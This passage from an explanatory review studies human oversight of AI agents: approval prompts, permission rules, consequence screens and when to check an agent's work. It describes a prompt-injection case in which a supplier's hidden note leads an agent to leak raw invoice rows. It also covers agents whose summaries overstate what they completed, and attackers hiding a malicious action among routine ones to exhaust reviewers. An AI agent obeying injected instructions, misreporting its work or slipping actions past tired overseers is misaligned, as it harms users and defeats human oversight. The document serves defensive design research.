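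Broad categories explain less of what happened in the 22 cases where someone answered "never" to both examples or "automatically" to both. People chose the matching rule in only 11 of these cases and chose "ask" in ten. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. People knew what they wanted in the two examples but were reluctant to decide every future action the same way.

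That reluctance let through more overreach involving private information, where both scripted actions were overreach. Twenty-three people chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 requests. If they had all chosen "never", the group would have blocked 53% of overreach instead of 40%, without blocking any required actions. But they couldn't have known that in advance, and a real assistant sometimes needs to read messages to do what its user wants.

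People may find it easier to commit to "always" or "never" when the question is narrower. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 people whether a future assistant could share particular pieces of data with particular tools. They answered "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7% of the time, and left a little over half of the decisions open for next time. Yan's participants left 81% of their rules open, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute that gap to the wording of the questions. Answers in Wu and colleagues' study also varied by subject, with people choosing "always" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment and 22.2% of those about finance.

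People might also choose "never" more readily if they could easily change that choice later. Michael and Roesner found that few of the research systems they surveyed let users edit or revoke permissions they had granted.

### Which overreach people accept

The seven actions ranged from a helpful phone call to reading private messages. The table gives the share of prompts that people approved.

| Overreach action | Approved every action | Decided what a model passed on | Wrote rules |
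|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

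The airport call is hard to describe as an error. Nobody requested it, but it costs nothing and might save the user a wasted trip. The lounge pass is less clear, since some travelers would be delighted and others would want their $25 back. Reading private messages is harder to defend as a helpful extra, because it irreversibly exposes other people's words as well as the user's own.

Whether an approval was an error depends on which of Yan's two standards applies: what the task authorized or what the person prefers. The task didn't authorize the lounge pass, but someone may be glad to have it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agent products similarly separate what an agent may do from what the user meant it to do.

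All 133 of the rule-writers' approvals were errors by the first standard, but far fewer were by the second. In 56 cases, the assistant asked a rule-writer to approve a kind of action that the same person had earlier said it should never take. Rule-writers approved 24 of these. Those approvals contradict an earlier answer, although some people may have changed their minds for a good reason. Where someone had earlier said "ask me first", approving and refusing were both consistent with that answer.

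At the end, participants saw a list of the actions that had run and marked each one as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Those answers would be the best evidence of how many approvals people regretted, but the paper doesn't report them. They would also be hard to interpret, because this was a simulation and a lounge pass cost participants nothing. The low stakes probably made people more willing to approve actions, so the approval rates in all three groups may be higher than they would be in real life.

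Even without the airport call, the rule-writers did worse. For the other six actions, people approved 32% of prompts in the first group, 40% in the second and 61% among the rule-writers. Whatever made the rule-writers more permissive also affected their decisions about spending, deletion and private information.

People may also approve extras because they assume the agent needs them. In the data-sharing study by Wu and colleagues, participants shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed the task required it, and refused 62.5% of the time when they correctly recognized it as unnecessary. A traveler who assumes an assistant must read bank transactions to plan a trip budget may approve the request without feeling they are granting anything extra.

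### Why the rule-writers approved more

Selection could explain only part of the difference. People who would have refused an action could write a "never" rule, which would keep their refusals out of the prompts. But if the rule-writers had been as permissive as the first group, they would have approved 40.3% of all 245 overreach actions, or about 99. Even if all 99 had been among the 199 prompts, the approval rate would have been 50%, well below the actual 66.8%. Selection also doesn't affect the share of overreach blocked, which counts every action, whether or not a prompt appeared.

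Yan's recruitment of participants is a more serious concern. The software first assigned people to groups at random, but Yan later recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone, to bring its size closer to the others. These latecomers may have differed from the original participants, but they did not create the result. Among the first 94 participants, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved everything, with a plausible range of about 10 to 40 points.

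Only 16 of those 94 were rule-writers. Such a small group would be unlikely if each person had an equal chance of joining each group. The count includes only people who finished, so some may have quit when the software asked them to write rules. If so, those who stayed might have been more patient or agreeable than the people in the other groups. A larger study should report how many people left at each step.

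Fatigue is a poor explanation, because the rule-writers answered about seven fewer prompts than the first group and about as many as the second. Haste is harder to exclude. The rule-writers spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the first group and 12 in the second, but the groups answered different mixes of easy and difficult prompts.

Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already taken precautions. Research on privacy makes this plausible. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein invited 132 students to answer questions for profiles on a new campus website. They told some students that the site would publish every profile, and others that it would publish a random half. The second group had a lower risk of exposure but less control over publication, and they answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8%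 in the first group. Greater control seems to have made students more willing to answer, despite the higher risk.

If the same thing happened here, the rule-writers should have felt more in control than the others, but they did not report this. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because Yan measured the feeling with one question after all the decisions were over.

Another possibility is that the rule-writers read the prompt as proof that the assistant was behaving well, since they had told it to ask and it did. The second group knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request, which gave them a reason for suspicion. This might help explain why the rule-writers approved more than the second group, but it doesn't explain why the first group, which had no such hint, approved the least.

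The data therefore show where the rule-writers' protection failed, but not why. If the rule-writers had answered their 199 prompts as the first group answered prompts for the same actions, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than the first group did. A researcher could look for the cause by having half the participants write rules, then showing everyone the same prompts regardless of those rules. Any difference in their answers would come from having written the rules.

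### Feeling in control

Participants also rated how hard the process felt, how unsure they were of their choices, how much control they felt, how well they understood each decision, and whether they would use the interface with a real assistant. None of the five ratings differed reliably between the rule-writers and either of the other groups. People in all three groups said they felt highly in control, although the rule-writers let through an average of 4.2 overreach actions out of seven, compared with 2.8 in the first group.

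The participants were right in one sense, since a person who approves a lounge pass has controlled whether the assistant buys it. But nobody told them which actions went beyond the task, and their approvals had no bad consequences, so they had little chance to learn that their supervision was weak. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed a modest difference in the ratings.

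A company that judged these interfaces by satisfaction alone would have no reason to avoid the least protective one, and might choose it over approving everything because it shows fewer prompts. People can even worry more when the risk is lower. In a second experiment, Brandimarte and colleagues found that students worried more about privacy when publication was uncertain and only other students could see the site than when publication was certain and faculty could see it too. Satisfaction still matters because people turn off tools they dislike, but companies also need to measure how much overreach gets through.

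### Rules that settle something

More specific rules could have separated some of the overreach from the required actions. "Never post publicly" would have blocked the travel announcement while still letting the assistant message a roommate. "Never delete permanently" would have protected the timesheet while still letting the assistant move the duplicate itinerary to the trash. Together with a rule against reading private messages and bank records, these rules would have blocked four of the seven overreach actions and none of the required ones. But they are easy to write when the script is already known, and a real user would have to guess what the assistant might try.

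A spending limit would not have helped here, because the required ride cost $35, more than either the lounge pass or the insurance. Any limit that allowed the ride would also have allowed both extras. The ride differed from the extras in its purpose, and a rule about purpose needs a person or a model to judge whether a purchase serves the task.

Even a "never" rule works only if the software recognizes the action. Yan built a classifier that uses a language model to sort tools by consequence, and tested it on 120 hand-labeled tools, including many difficult cases. In simulation, "never" rules based on the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11%. The classifier also considered only what each tool could do in general, so it could not tell a harmless use from a risky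 one. Yan therefore checked the categories by hand for the experiment, and does not consider the classifier reliable enough to enforce limits on its own.

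## Approval screens that show consequences

Yan's classifier evaluated each tool separately, so it could not have caught harm that arises only from a combination of steps. Hossain and colleagues begin *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with such a case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor.

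The user allows the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A prompt that gave just those three facts would look the same if the file held only totals, so it can't help anyone tell a correct action from a mistaken one. Citibank's warning that funds would leave the bank had the same flaw. The action is wrong because of something the agent did earlier and a restriction the user stated before that, and the tool call includes neither.

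Here, a user who remembered the restriction would see the problem on opening the attachment. In other cases, even the contents don't show whether sending them would break a restriction. Suppose the user had said that nothing from the salary records may leave the company, and the agent asks to send a table of average pay by department. The table looks the same whether the agent copied it from a published report or calculated it from the salary records.

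Hossain and colleagues call these cumulative violations. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

### The screen and the record behind it

The Cumulative Consent Ledger interface shows the user's original restriction word for word at the top of the screen. Below it, a card lists the tool, the file and the recipient, taken from the system's record of the pending action rather than the agent's description. The file's history appears beside the card.

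The screen shows a short statement of the combined effect directly above the decision buttons. In the invoice case, it begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", followed by a note that sending it would transfer the file to the approved auditor. The screen highlights the earlier steps that support this statement, and the user can open them to check. The statement doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare the statement with the restriction.

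The statement depends on a record of where each file came from. Software outside the agent's control logs every tool call, with its actual inputs and effects. When the agent creates a file, the software links it to everything the agent is known to have used to make it, and the new file inherits the sources of those inputs. If *L*(*z*) is the set of sources behind a file *z*, and the agent makes *z* from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, then

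*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ).

The raw invoices therefore remain among the sources of `report.csv` even if the agent passes the rows through two temporary files. But the sources alone can't show whether the agent followed "summary totals only", because it has to read the raw rows even to calculate the totals. The software must also check whether the agent added the rows up or copied them.

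The software then classifies the pending action as allowed, a violation or unknown. An action is unknown if the record has a gap, for example because the agent used an outside service that the software can't observe. The unknown label avoids giving users false reassurance. It also avoids warning of violations without evidence, which might teach users to ignore warnings about real ones.

Hossain and colleagues tested the software on 120 harmful and 120 harmless requests. It flagged 107 of the harmful ones, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also flagged five of the harmless ones. Even at that low rate, more than four in five alerts would be false if only one request in 100 were harmful. Without the links between files, the software flagged 60% of cumulative violations, down from 86%.

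The software can also use the same record to block actions without asking anyone. When it blocked both violations and unknowns, successful attacks fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 against one agent and from 58 to 7 against the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. But when the researchers removed parts of the record, blocking the unknowns cut the completion of harmless tasks to 77%. Both agents ran on small open models, far weaker than those in current products, and many real tools don't report everything they do.

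A record like this is also useful after the approval. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners care about being able to work out what an agent did.

### Eighty people and four screens

To test the interface on people, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and split them into four groups of 20, each of which saw a different screen. They don't say whether they assigned people to the groups at random. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

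| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

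Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Approvals of harmful requests fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the third. The third and fourth screens contained the same facts, so the further drop of about eight points reflects how the fourth screen arranged them.

The third screen added both the user's restriction and the log, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Designers would benefit from knowing, because quoting the user takes almost no work, while a reliable log requires software that records every step.

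People also refused more harmless requests as the screens became more detailed, so some of the improvement could come from greater suspicion of all requests. The formulas for sensitivity and criterion, introduced earlier for rare targets, can separate this effect from a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In each group's combined answers, sensitivity rose from 1.26 with the short description to 1.77 with the consequence screen, and the criterion fell from 0.75 to 0.19. People became both better at telling the requests apart and more willing to refuse. If only the criterion had changed, they would have refused 67% of harmful requests and 21% of harmless ones, rather than the 76% and 14% they refused with the consequence screen.

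The benefit of the arrangement is much less certain than the benefit of the information. People approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 with the consequence screen. After adjustment for differences between people and between cases, the consequence screen lowered approvals of harmful requests by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may have made no difference. With 20 people per screen, a few individuals can have a large effect on the result. Two people who approved everything would account for 12 harmful approvals, more than the difference of 10 between the groups.

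The evidence on speed is slightly stronger. People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence screen than with the log, though the plausible range for the difference only just excludes zero.

The consequence screen made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, as people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen. Task length wasn't the reason, since in the longest tasks, which had 12 steps, people approved 13 of 60 harmful requests with the consequence screen and 20 of 60 with the log. These groups are small and overlap, but one short statement may leave out too much when data has passed through several files. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for such cases.

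Even with the best screen, which showed both the restriction and the consequence, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. Users who wrote the restriction themselves might do better, because the volunteers, like Anthropic's paid testers, had little at stake. But half of the requests the volunteers saw were harmful. Real users would see harmful requests much more rarely and so miss a larger share of them.

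The consequence screen also takes about 17 seconds longer to read than a short description. Suppose one request in 100 were harmful and people behaved as they did in the experiment. For each additional harmful request they stopped, users would spend about 90 more minutes reading and wrongly refuse about 19 more harmless requests. The extra reading and mistaken refusals might be acceptable for requests to send company files to an outsider, but not for requests to run a project's tests.

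### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

Hossain and colleagues showed people only correct statements. When statements are wrong, a clear, well-organized screen could do harm because it might make them more convincing. Three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) give some reason to worry about this. In each, 12 employees of a large technology company checked the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web.

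In the first study, people used the agent's existing display, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. They ran three tasks at once and often ended up with wrong results. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza with two side dishes, believed a log entry that listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed two.

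The second study compared three shorter summaries of finished tasks. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps and another was a paragraph with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements for the answer and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests.

| Summary | Wrong answers that people identified | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the steps | 39% | 391 seconds |
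| Paragraph with links | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so easier tasks might explain some of the gap. But people's explanations also count against the flowchart, because several who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps is weak evidence that the agent carried out each one correctly. The same limit applies to plans. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands, but approving a good plan doesn't verify that the agent carries it out correctly.

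For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the requirements and assumptions, with links to the steps and screenshots behind each one. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new display and four with a version of the old one.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
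| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they were wrong. The study was too small to measure any of these effects precisely. The time saved could plausibly be zero, and the plausible range for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero.

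One likely reason for the extra confidence is that the display put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent had reported as complete. The researchers added the marks by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was wrong, so the display repeated the agent's errors in a more persuasive form. Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem by building their statements from a separate record. In their experiment, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence screen than with the log. But their record missed some violations, and they did not test what people do when the statement is wrong or incomplete. They propose that experiment, and it should be done before anyone relies on such a screen for serious decisions.

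The requirements list marked what the agent had failed to find, as the "unknown" verdict does, and approval prompts could do the same. A participant in the second study ranked the list first partly because the other two summaries had conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". If an agent proposes to pay an invoice without having found the original order, the prompt should show this beside the amount.

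### Approving exactly what runs

An accurate approval screen offers no protection if the software then runs something else. The simplest safeguard is to store the approved action, run only that action, and ask for approval again if any detail changes. However, the same command can still have different effects from one run to the next.

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) gives a harmless example. A developer approves the exact command `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves a snapshot of selected changes to a project. The project has a hook, a program that runs automatically before each snapshot and, in this case, adds every changed file. When the agent later runs the command unchanged, the snapshot includes an edit to a scratch file that the developer never meant to save. This happened in 9 of 20 test runs with Claude Code. Wang set up the hook for the test, so the figure doesn't show how often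 this happens in ordinary projects, though hooks of this kind are common.

Wang also built a prototype that ties each approval to a particular user, agent, session, tool and set of inputs. It stopped a second agent from using an approval given to the first, and a later session from reusing an old one. It made no reliable difference to the snapshot problem, because none of those details had changed. To prevent the snapshot problem, the software would have to work out which files the snapshot will contain, show the list in the prompt, and check it again before saving.

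Most prompts show the command rather than its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts uninformative approval prompts as a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it analyzed. One of its examples is `python3 setup.py`, which hides the script's contents, as `npm run analyze` did in the browser game.

The European Union already applies a stricter rule to many online payments, tying the payer's approval to a specific amount and recipient. The payer must confirm with two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint, which together produce a single-use code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the payment provider must show the payer the amount and the recipient, and the code is valid only for those. If someone approves €40 for a bookshop and the amount changes to €400, or the receiving account changes, the code no longer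 works. The provider must also protect what the payer sees from tampering. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the named recipients.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies this principle to agents and argues that trusted software should generate the prompt from the action itself, not from the agent's description of it. A payment has two obvious details that the approval must cover, but other actions have more. For an email, the approval would have to cover every recipient, including those on blind copy, the text, and the contents of each attachment. If it covered only the filename `report.csv`, the agent could change the file's contents after the user had approved it. To prevent this, the software can calculate a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes whenever the contents do, and check that it still matches just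 before sending.

Locking the approved details would not have solved the original invoice problem, because the auditor would still have received exactly the file that the user approved, including the raw rows. An agent handling sensitive files needs both the payment rule, which guarantees that the approved action is the one that happens, and the consequence statement, which helps the user decide whether to approve it.

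European lawmakers are replacing the law behind the payment rules. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to none, with Parliament still to vote. Under the draft, payments that a merchant initiates without the payer's involvement don't need the customer's confirmation. Berryman's *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT* (2026) argues that this exemption doesn't cover a purchase made when a customer tells an agent "buy me this", because the customer has triggered the payment. Payments under a standing agreement directly with the merchant could still qualify.

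The rules in force also let providers skip the confirmation for several kinds of low-risk payment, but these exemptions are stricter than most agents' allow rules. A payer can keep a list of trusted recipients, but adding a name requires the full two-part confirmation, not just a click as in VS Code. Providers can also exempt payments of up to €30, as long as those made since the last full confirmation total no more than €100 or number no more than five. An agent's allow rule could have a similar limit, so that a user who lets the agent make small purchases without asking would see a full prompt again after the fifth.

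## Deciding when an agent should stop and ask

The European limit of five small payments does not depend on how often payments go wrong. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates when a user should check an agent's work, based on how often the agent makes mistakes and how long they take to fix. An agent that stops after every step wastes the user's time, but one that stops only at the end may have built every later step on a mistake in the first.

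### How people repair an agent's errors

Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. People usually went through four stages:

1. **Confirm:** they compared the result with what they had wanted.
2. **Diagnose:** if something was wrong, they went back to the beginning and inspected the steps in order until they found the first error.
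3. **Correct:** they told the agent how to fix it.
4. **Redo:** they waited while the agent repeated the work from that step onward.

People reached the third stage in 33 of the 40 runs. In five others, they missed an error, sometimes because they expected the agent to fix it later. Seven of the eight people disliked having to wait until the end to check.

### Calculating where to check

The model finds the schedule with the lowest expected time. If each step is equally reliable and takes equally long, its formula is

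*T*(*i*, *j*) = *t*₁ + *a*ʲ⁻ⁱ *V*(*j*) + Σ *a*ᵐ⁻ⁱ⁻¹(1 − *a*) [(*m* − *i*)*t*₂ + *t*₃ + (*j* − *m* + 1)*t*₄ + *V*(*m* − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The symbols mean the following:

- *T*(*i*, *j*) is the expected time spent on checks and repairs until the task is finished, if the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and next checks after step *j*.
- *V*(*j*) is the same expected time from step *j* onward with the best choice of later checks. It is zero once the user has confirmed the last step.
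- *a* is the chance that the agent gets a step right. The chance that every step since the last check is right is therefore *a*ʲ⁻ⁱ, and the chance that *m* is the first wrong step is *a*ᵐ⁻ⁱ⁻¹(1 − *a*).
- *t*₁ is the time to confirm a result, *t*₂ to inspect one step during diagnosis, *t*₃ to explain the correction, and *t*₄ for the agent to redo one step.

The square brackets contain the time taken to deal with an error at step *m*. The user inspects *m* − *i* steps, explains the correction and waits for the agent to redo *j* − *m* + 1 steps. The task then continues from the last good step, *m* − 1. Since the user always checks the final step, the software can start there and work backwards to find the best position for each earlier check.

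The table is for a ten-step task in which confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing one takes 10, as in one of the researchers' simulations. It leaves out the agent's first run and the time spent explaining corrections, because neither depends on where the checks are.

| Chance of error per step | Best steps to check after | Time with those checks | Time checking only at the end | Time checking every step |
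|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 18 seconds | 18 seconds | 102 seconds |
| 5% | 5, 10 | 45 seconds | 52 seconds | 112 seconds |
| 10% | 4, 7, 10 | 71 seconds | 96 seconds | 126 seconds |
| 20% | 3, 6, 8, 10 | 120 seconds | 197 seconds | 158 seconds |

An agent with a 10% error rate per step would complete all ten steps correctly only 35% of the time. More reliable agents need fewer checks, and at a 1% error rate a single check at the end is best.

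The number of checks matters more than their exact positions. At a 10% error rate, moving the first check from step 4 to step 3 adds only about a tenth of a second. Zhou and colleagues' simulations support this, since their schedule was only slightly faster than random schedules with the best average number of checks.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end.

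Intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The reduction was 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for the game and 7.5% for image editing. Afterwards, 39 people (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred checking at the end.

Each run in the main comparison contained a planted error. Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. At the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would contain no error, and extra checks would only slow those down, so the average saving in ordinary use could be smaller.

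Participants spent about 78% of the total time waiting for the agent to work. Someone who does other work while waiting loses less from a late error, but each check interrupts that work. The experiment did not measure the effect of these interruptions, because supervising the agent was the participants' only task.

### What the schedule leaves out

The model counts only time and assumes that the user can repair every error. Suppose an agent pays a supplier at step 7 of a task with checks after steps 5 and 10. At the second check, the user may find that the money went to the wrong account, but redoing step 7 would send a second payment without recovering the first. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other factors to the model, such as money and risk, and requiring a check for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

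The model also assumes that a user who checks a wrong result always notices and can find the first error. In five runs of the first study, people failed to identify an error. Two were hotel bookings in which it was unclear what counted as wrong. In the other three, people saw that the result was wrong but could not find the first error. People can also miss a problem entirely, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did when they approved a plainly dangerous command.

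### When a prompt is worth its cost

A simple rule can include both irreversible losses and imperfect attention. An approval prompt is better than letting the action run when

*pcL* > *I* + (1 − *p*)*fD*.

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *c* is the catch rate, and *L* is the loss that a refusal avoids. On the other side, *I* is the loss from interrupting the user, *f* is the rate of false refusals among harmless requests, and *D* is the loss from each false refusal.

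The figures below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the rule. They value the user's time at €60 an hour, or €1 a minute.

| | Edit to a project file | Transfer of €5,000 to a new recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, *p* | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Catch rate, *c* | 15% | 50% |
| Loss avoided, *L* | €10 (restoring the old version) | €5,000 |
| Interruption, *I* | €0.08 (5 seconds) | €0.50 (30 seconds) |
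| False refusal rate, *f* | 2% | 5% |
| Cost of a false refusal, *D* | €1 (the agent tries again) | €5 (the user makes the transfer) |
| **Expected saving from asking** | **€0.0015** | **€2.50** |
| **Expected cost of asking** | **€0.10** | **€0.75** |

Asking about the file edit costs nearly 70 times what it saves. Even a user who caught every harmful edit would save only one cent per prompt, so a better prompt would not make asking worthwhile.

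Whether the prompt is worthwhile for the transfer depends on the catch rate. At 50%, the prompt saves more than three times its cost, but at 15% it only breaks even. At the paid testers' catch rate of 13.6%, it would save 68 cents and cost 75. Letting the agent send €5,000 unsupervised still wouldn't be sensible, so the designer should either improve the prompt or stop the agent from making such transfers.

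### Running, asking or refusing

Software can act, ask, or do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) compares these options by their expected value. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft research system that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in the middle range, and opened the calendar and filled in the details if it was high.

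Asking is slightly worse than acting when the user wants the action, because it takes a moment of their time, but it is usually much better when they don't. The agent should therefore do nothing when the probability that the user wants the action is below one threshold, act when it is above a second, higher threshold, and ask when it is in between.

By the same reasoning, under the assumptions in the table, the software should let the €5,000 transfer run if the chance of harm is below about one in 3,300, refuse it if the chance is above about one in 590, and ask only between those values. The upper threshold is low because making the transfer by hand costs the user only €5, while a person who answers the prompt misses half of the harmful transfers.

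As the catch rate falls, the range in which asking is best narrows and eventually disappears. It exists only if

*c* − *f* > *I*/*D* + *I*/*L*.

The left side measures how much more often the user refuses harmful requests than harmless ones. Someone who clicks at random refuses both equally often, so asking them is never the best option. Asking about the transfer is the best option only if the catch rate exceeds 15%. Below that, the software should either run the transfer or refuse it without asking, depending on the chance of harm.

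Horvitz also pointed out that the thresholds depend on what the user is doing. For example, unwanted help is more disruptive when someone is concentrating on another task. LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long email, based on measurements of how long people read messages before turning to their calendar. An agent could similarly hold a non-urgent question until the user finishes typing.

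### How each prompt weakens the others

The rule so far treats each prompt separately, but people have limited attention. Böhme and Grossklags (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, argue that every false alarm or unnecessary request leaves users with less attention for everything else that needs it. Economists call this a negative externality, as when a factory's pollution harms people downstream. Likewise, a developer who adds a prompt to one tool isn't the one harmed when users then miss a harmful request in another. Böhme and Grossklags discuss a tax on the use of attention as one possible remedy.

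Suppose an agent attempts 200 actions in a day. The expected loss (*p* × *L*) is €5 for each of five transfers, €0.50 for each of 15 emails to customers, and €0.01 for each of 180 file edits. Each prompt takes ten seconds of a person's time, worth about 17 cents. The catch rate on a day with *n* prompts is 60% × 20/(20 + *n*), so it falls to 30% with 20 prompts. These numbers are again invented, and the example ignores false refusals.

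| Actions that trigger a prompt | Prompts | Catch rate | Loss prevented | Cost of interruptions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 5 | 48% | €12.00 | €0.83 | €11.17 |
| Transfers and emails | 20 | 30% | €9.75 | €3.33 | €6.42 |
| Everything | 200 | 5% | €1.87 | €33.33 | −€31.46 |

The best number of prompts is five, because the catch rate falls as prompts are added. If it stayed at 48%, asking about the emails too would be worthwhile, and the best number would be 20. Asking about the first email would prevent an expected loss of 23 cents, but it would cost 17 cents of the user's time and another 46 cents in lost protection, because the catch rate for the transfers would drop from 48% to 46%. A new prompt is worth adding only if it prevents a loss greater than these two costs combined.

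Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used 125 actions by coding agents to simulate how a reviewer becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set number of requests, its capacity. Its reliability then fell by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was asked about every action, and 42% got through when it was asked about 64% of actions.

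The simulation can't show that real reviewers behave this way, because Turan assumed the decline. Turan had also labeled two thirds of the actions as needing approval or a block. Most actions in ordinary use are harmless, so the best share there would probably be far smaller than 64%.

Some evidence from outside simulations also suggests that too many prompts weaken oversight. In Anthropic's test, people refused a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session than early on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which referring selected cases to reviewers, rather than every case, raised the share of true threats detected by about 15% at the same false-alarm rate. In the extreme case, users turn prompts off. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports analyzed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, and some users had chosen it to avoid answering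 hundreds of prompts per session.

An attacker can also exploit tired reviewers by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, a system that requested approval for 88% of routine actions let the malicious action through 40% of the time when it came after 50 routine ones. A system that requested approval for 26% still caught it every time at that point, but began to miss it after about 100 routine actions.

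### Limits on questions and several agents at once

One way to protect the user's attention is to limit how many questions an agent may ask. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried this with eight models doing customer service tasks for simulated users. The agents asked for missing information, such as a shopper's preferred size. Limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of their score. However, agents that asked nothing already earned much of the score, and the limited agents kept only 49% to 80% of the improvement that came from asking.

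Per unit of attention, questions after the third were worth about half as much as the average question. A fixed limit was much more effective than telling agents to ask sparingly, which reduced the attention required by only 16%. When an agent reached its limit, it carried on without the answer. That may be acceptable when the question is about a shopper's size, but an agent that has used up its approval prompts should not take a risky action.

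A person who supervises several agents has less attention for each one. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search for missing information themselves or ask a person who is only sometimes available. For each pair of tasks, they calculate the extra cost of sharing one person. Agents that ignore this cost tend to ask too often and search too little. In 864 simulated cases, accounting for it reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

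Their model also shows why the number of questions alone is a poor measure of an agent. An agent with other work to do can be right to ask early, because the answer may arrive while it is working. If it then finds the answer itself, it can withdraw the question. But the model's penalty for asking covers only the delay to other tasks, and the person in the model always answers correctly. With approval prompts, the more serious harm from asking is that the person's answers get worse.

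### Sorting actions by likelihood and size of harm

Few designers will calculate an expected loss for every action, but they can sort actions roughly.

| | Small loss | Large loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm is unlikely** | Run without asking, such as an edit to a project file | Ask, and show the details that would reveal the harm, such as the recipient of a large transfer |
| **Harm is likely** | Run with scheduled checks, such as a long series of image edits | Refuse, such as a payment to an account number found in an unexpected email |

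Zhou and colleagues' schedule fits the lower left box, where errors are common but repairable. Approval prompts belong mainly in the upper right box, as long as the user can tell a harmful action from a harmless one.

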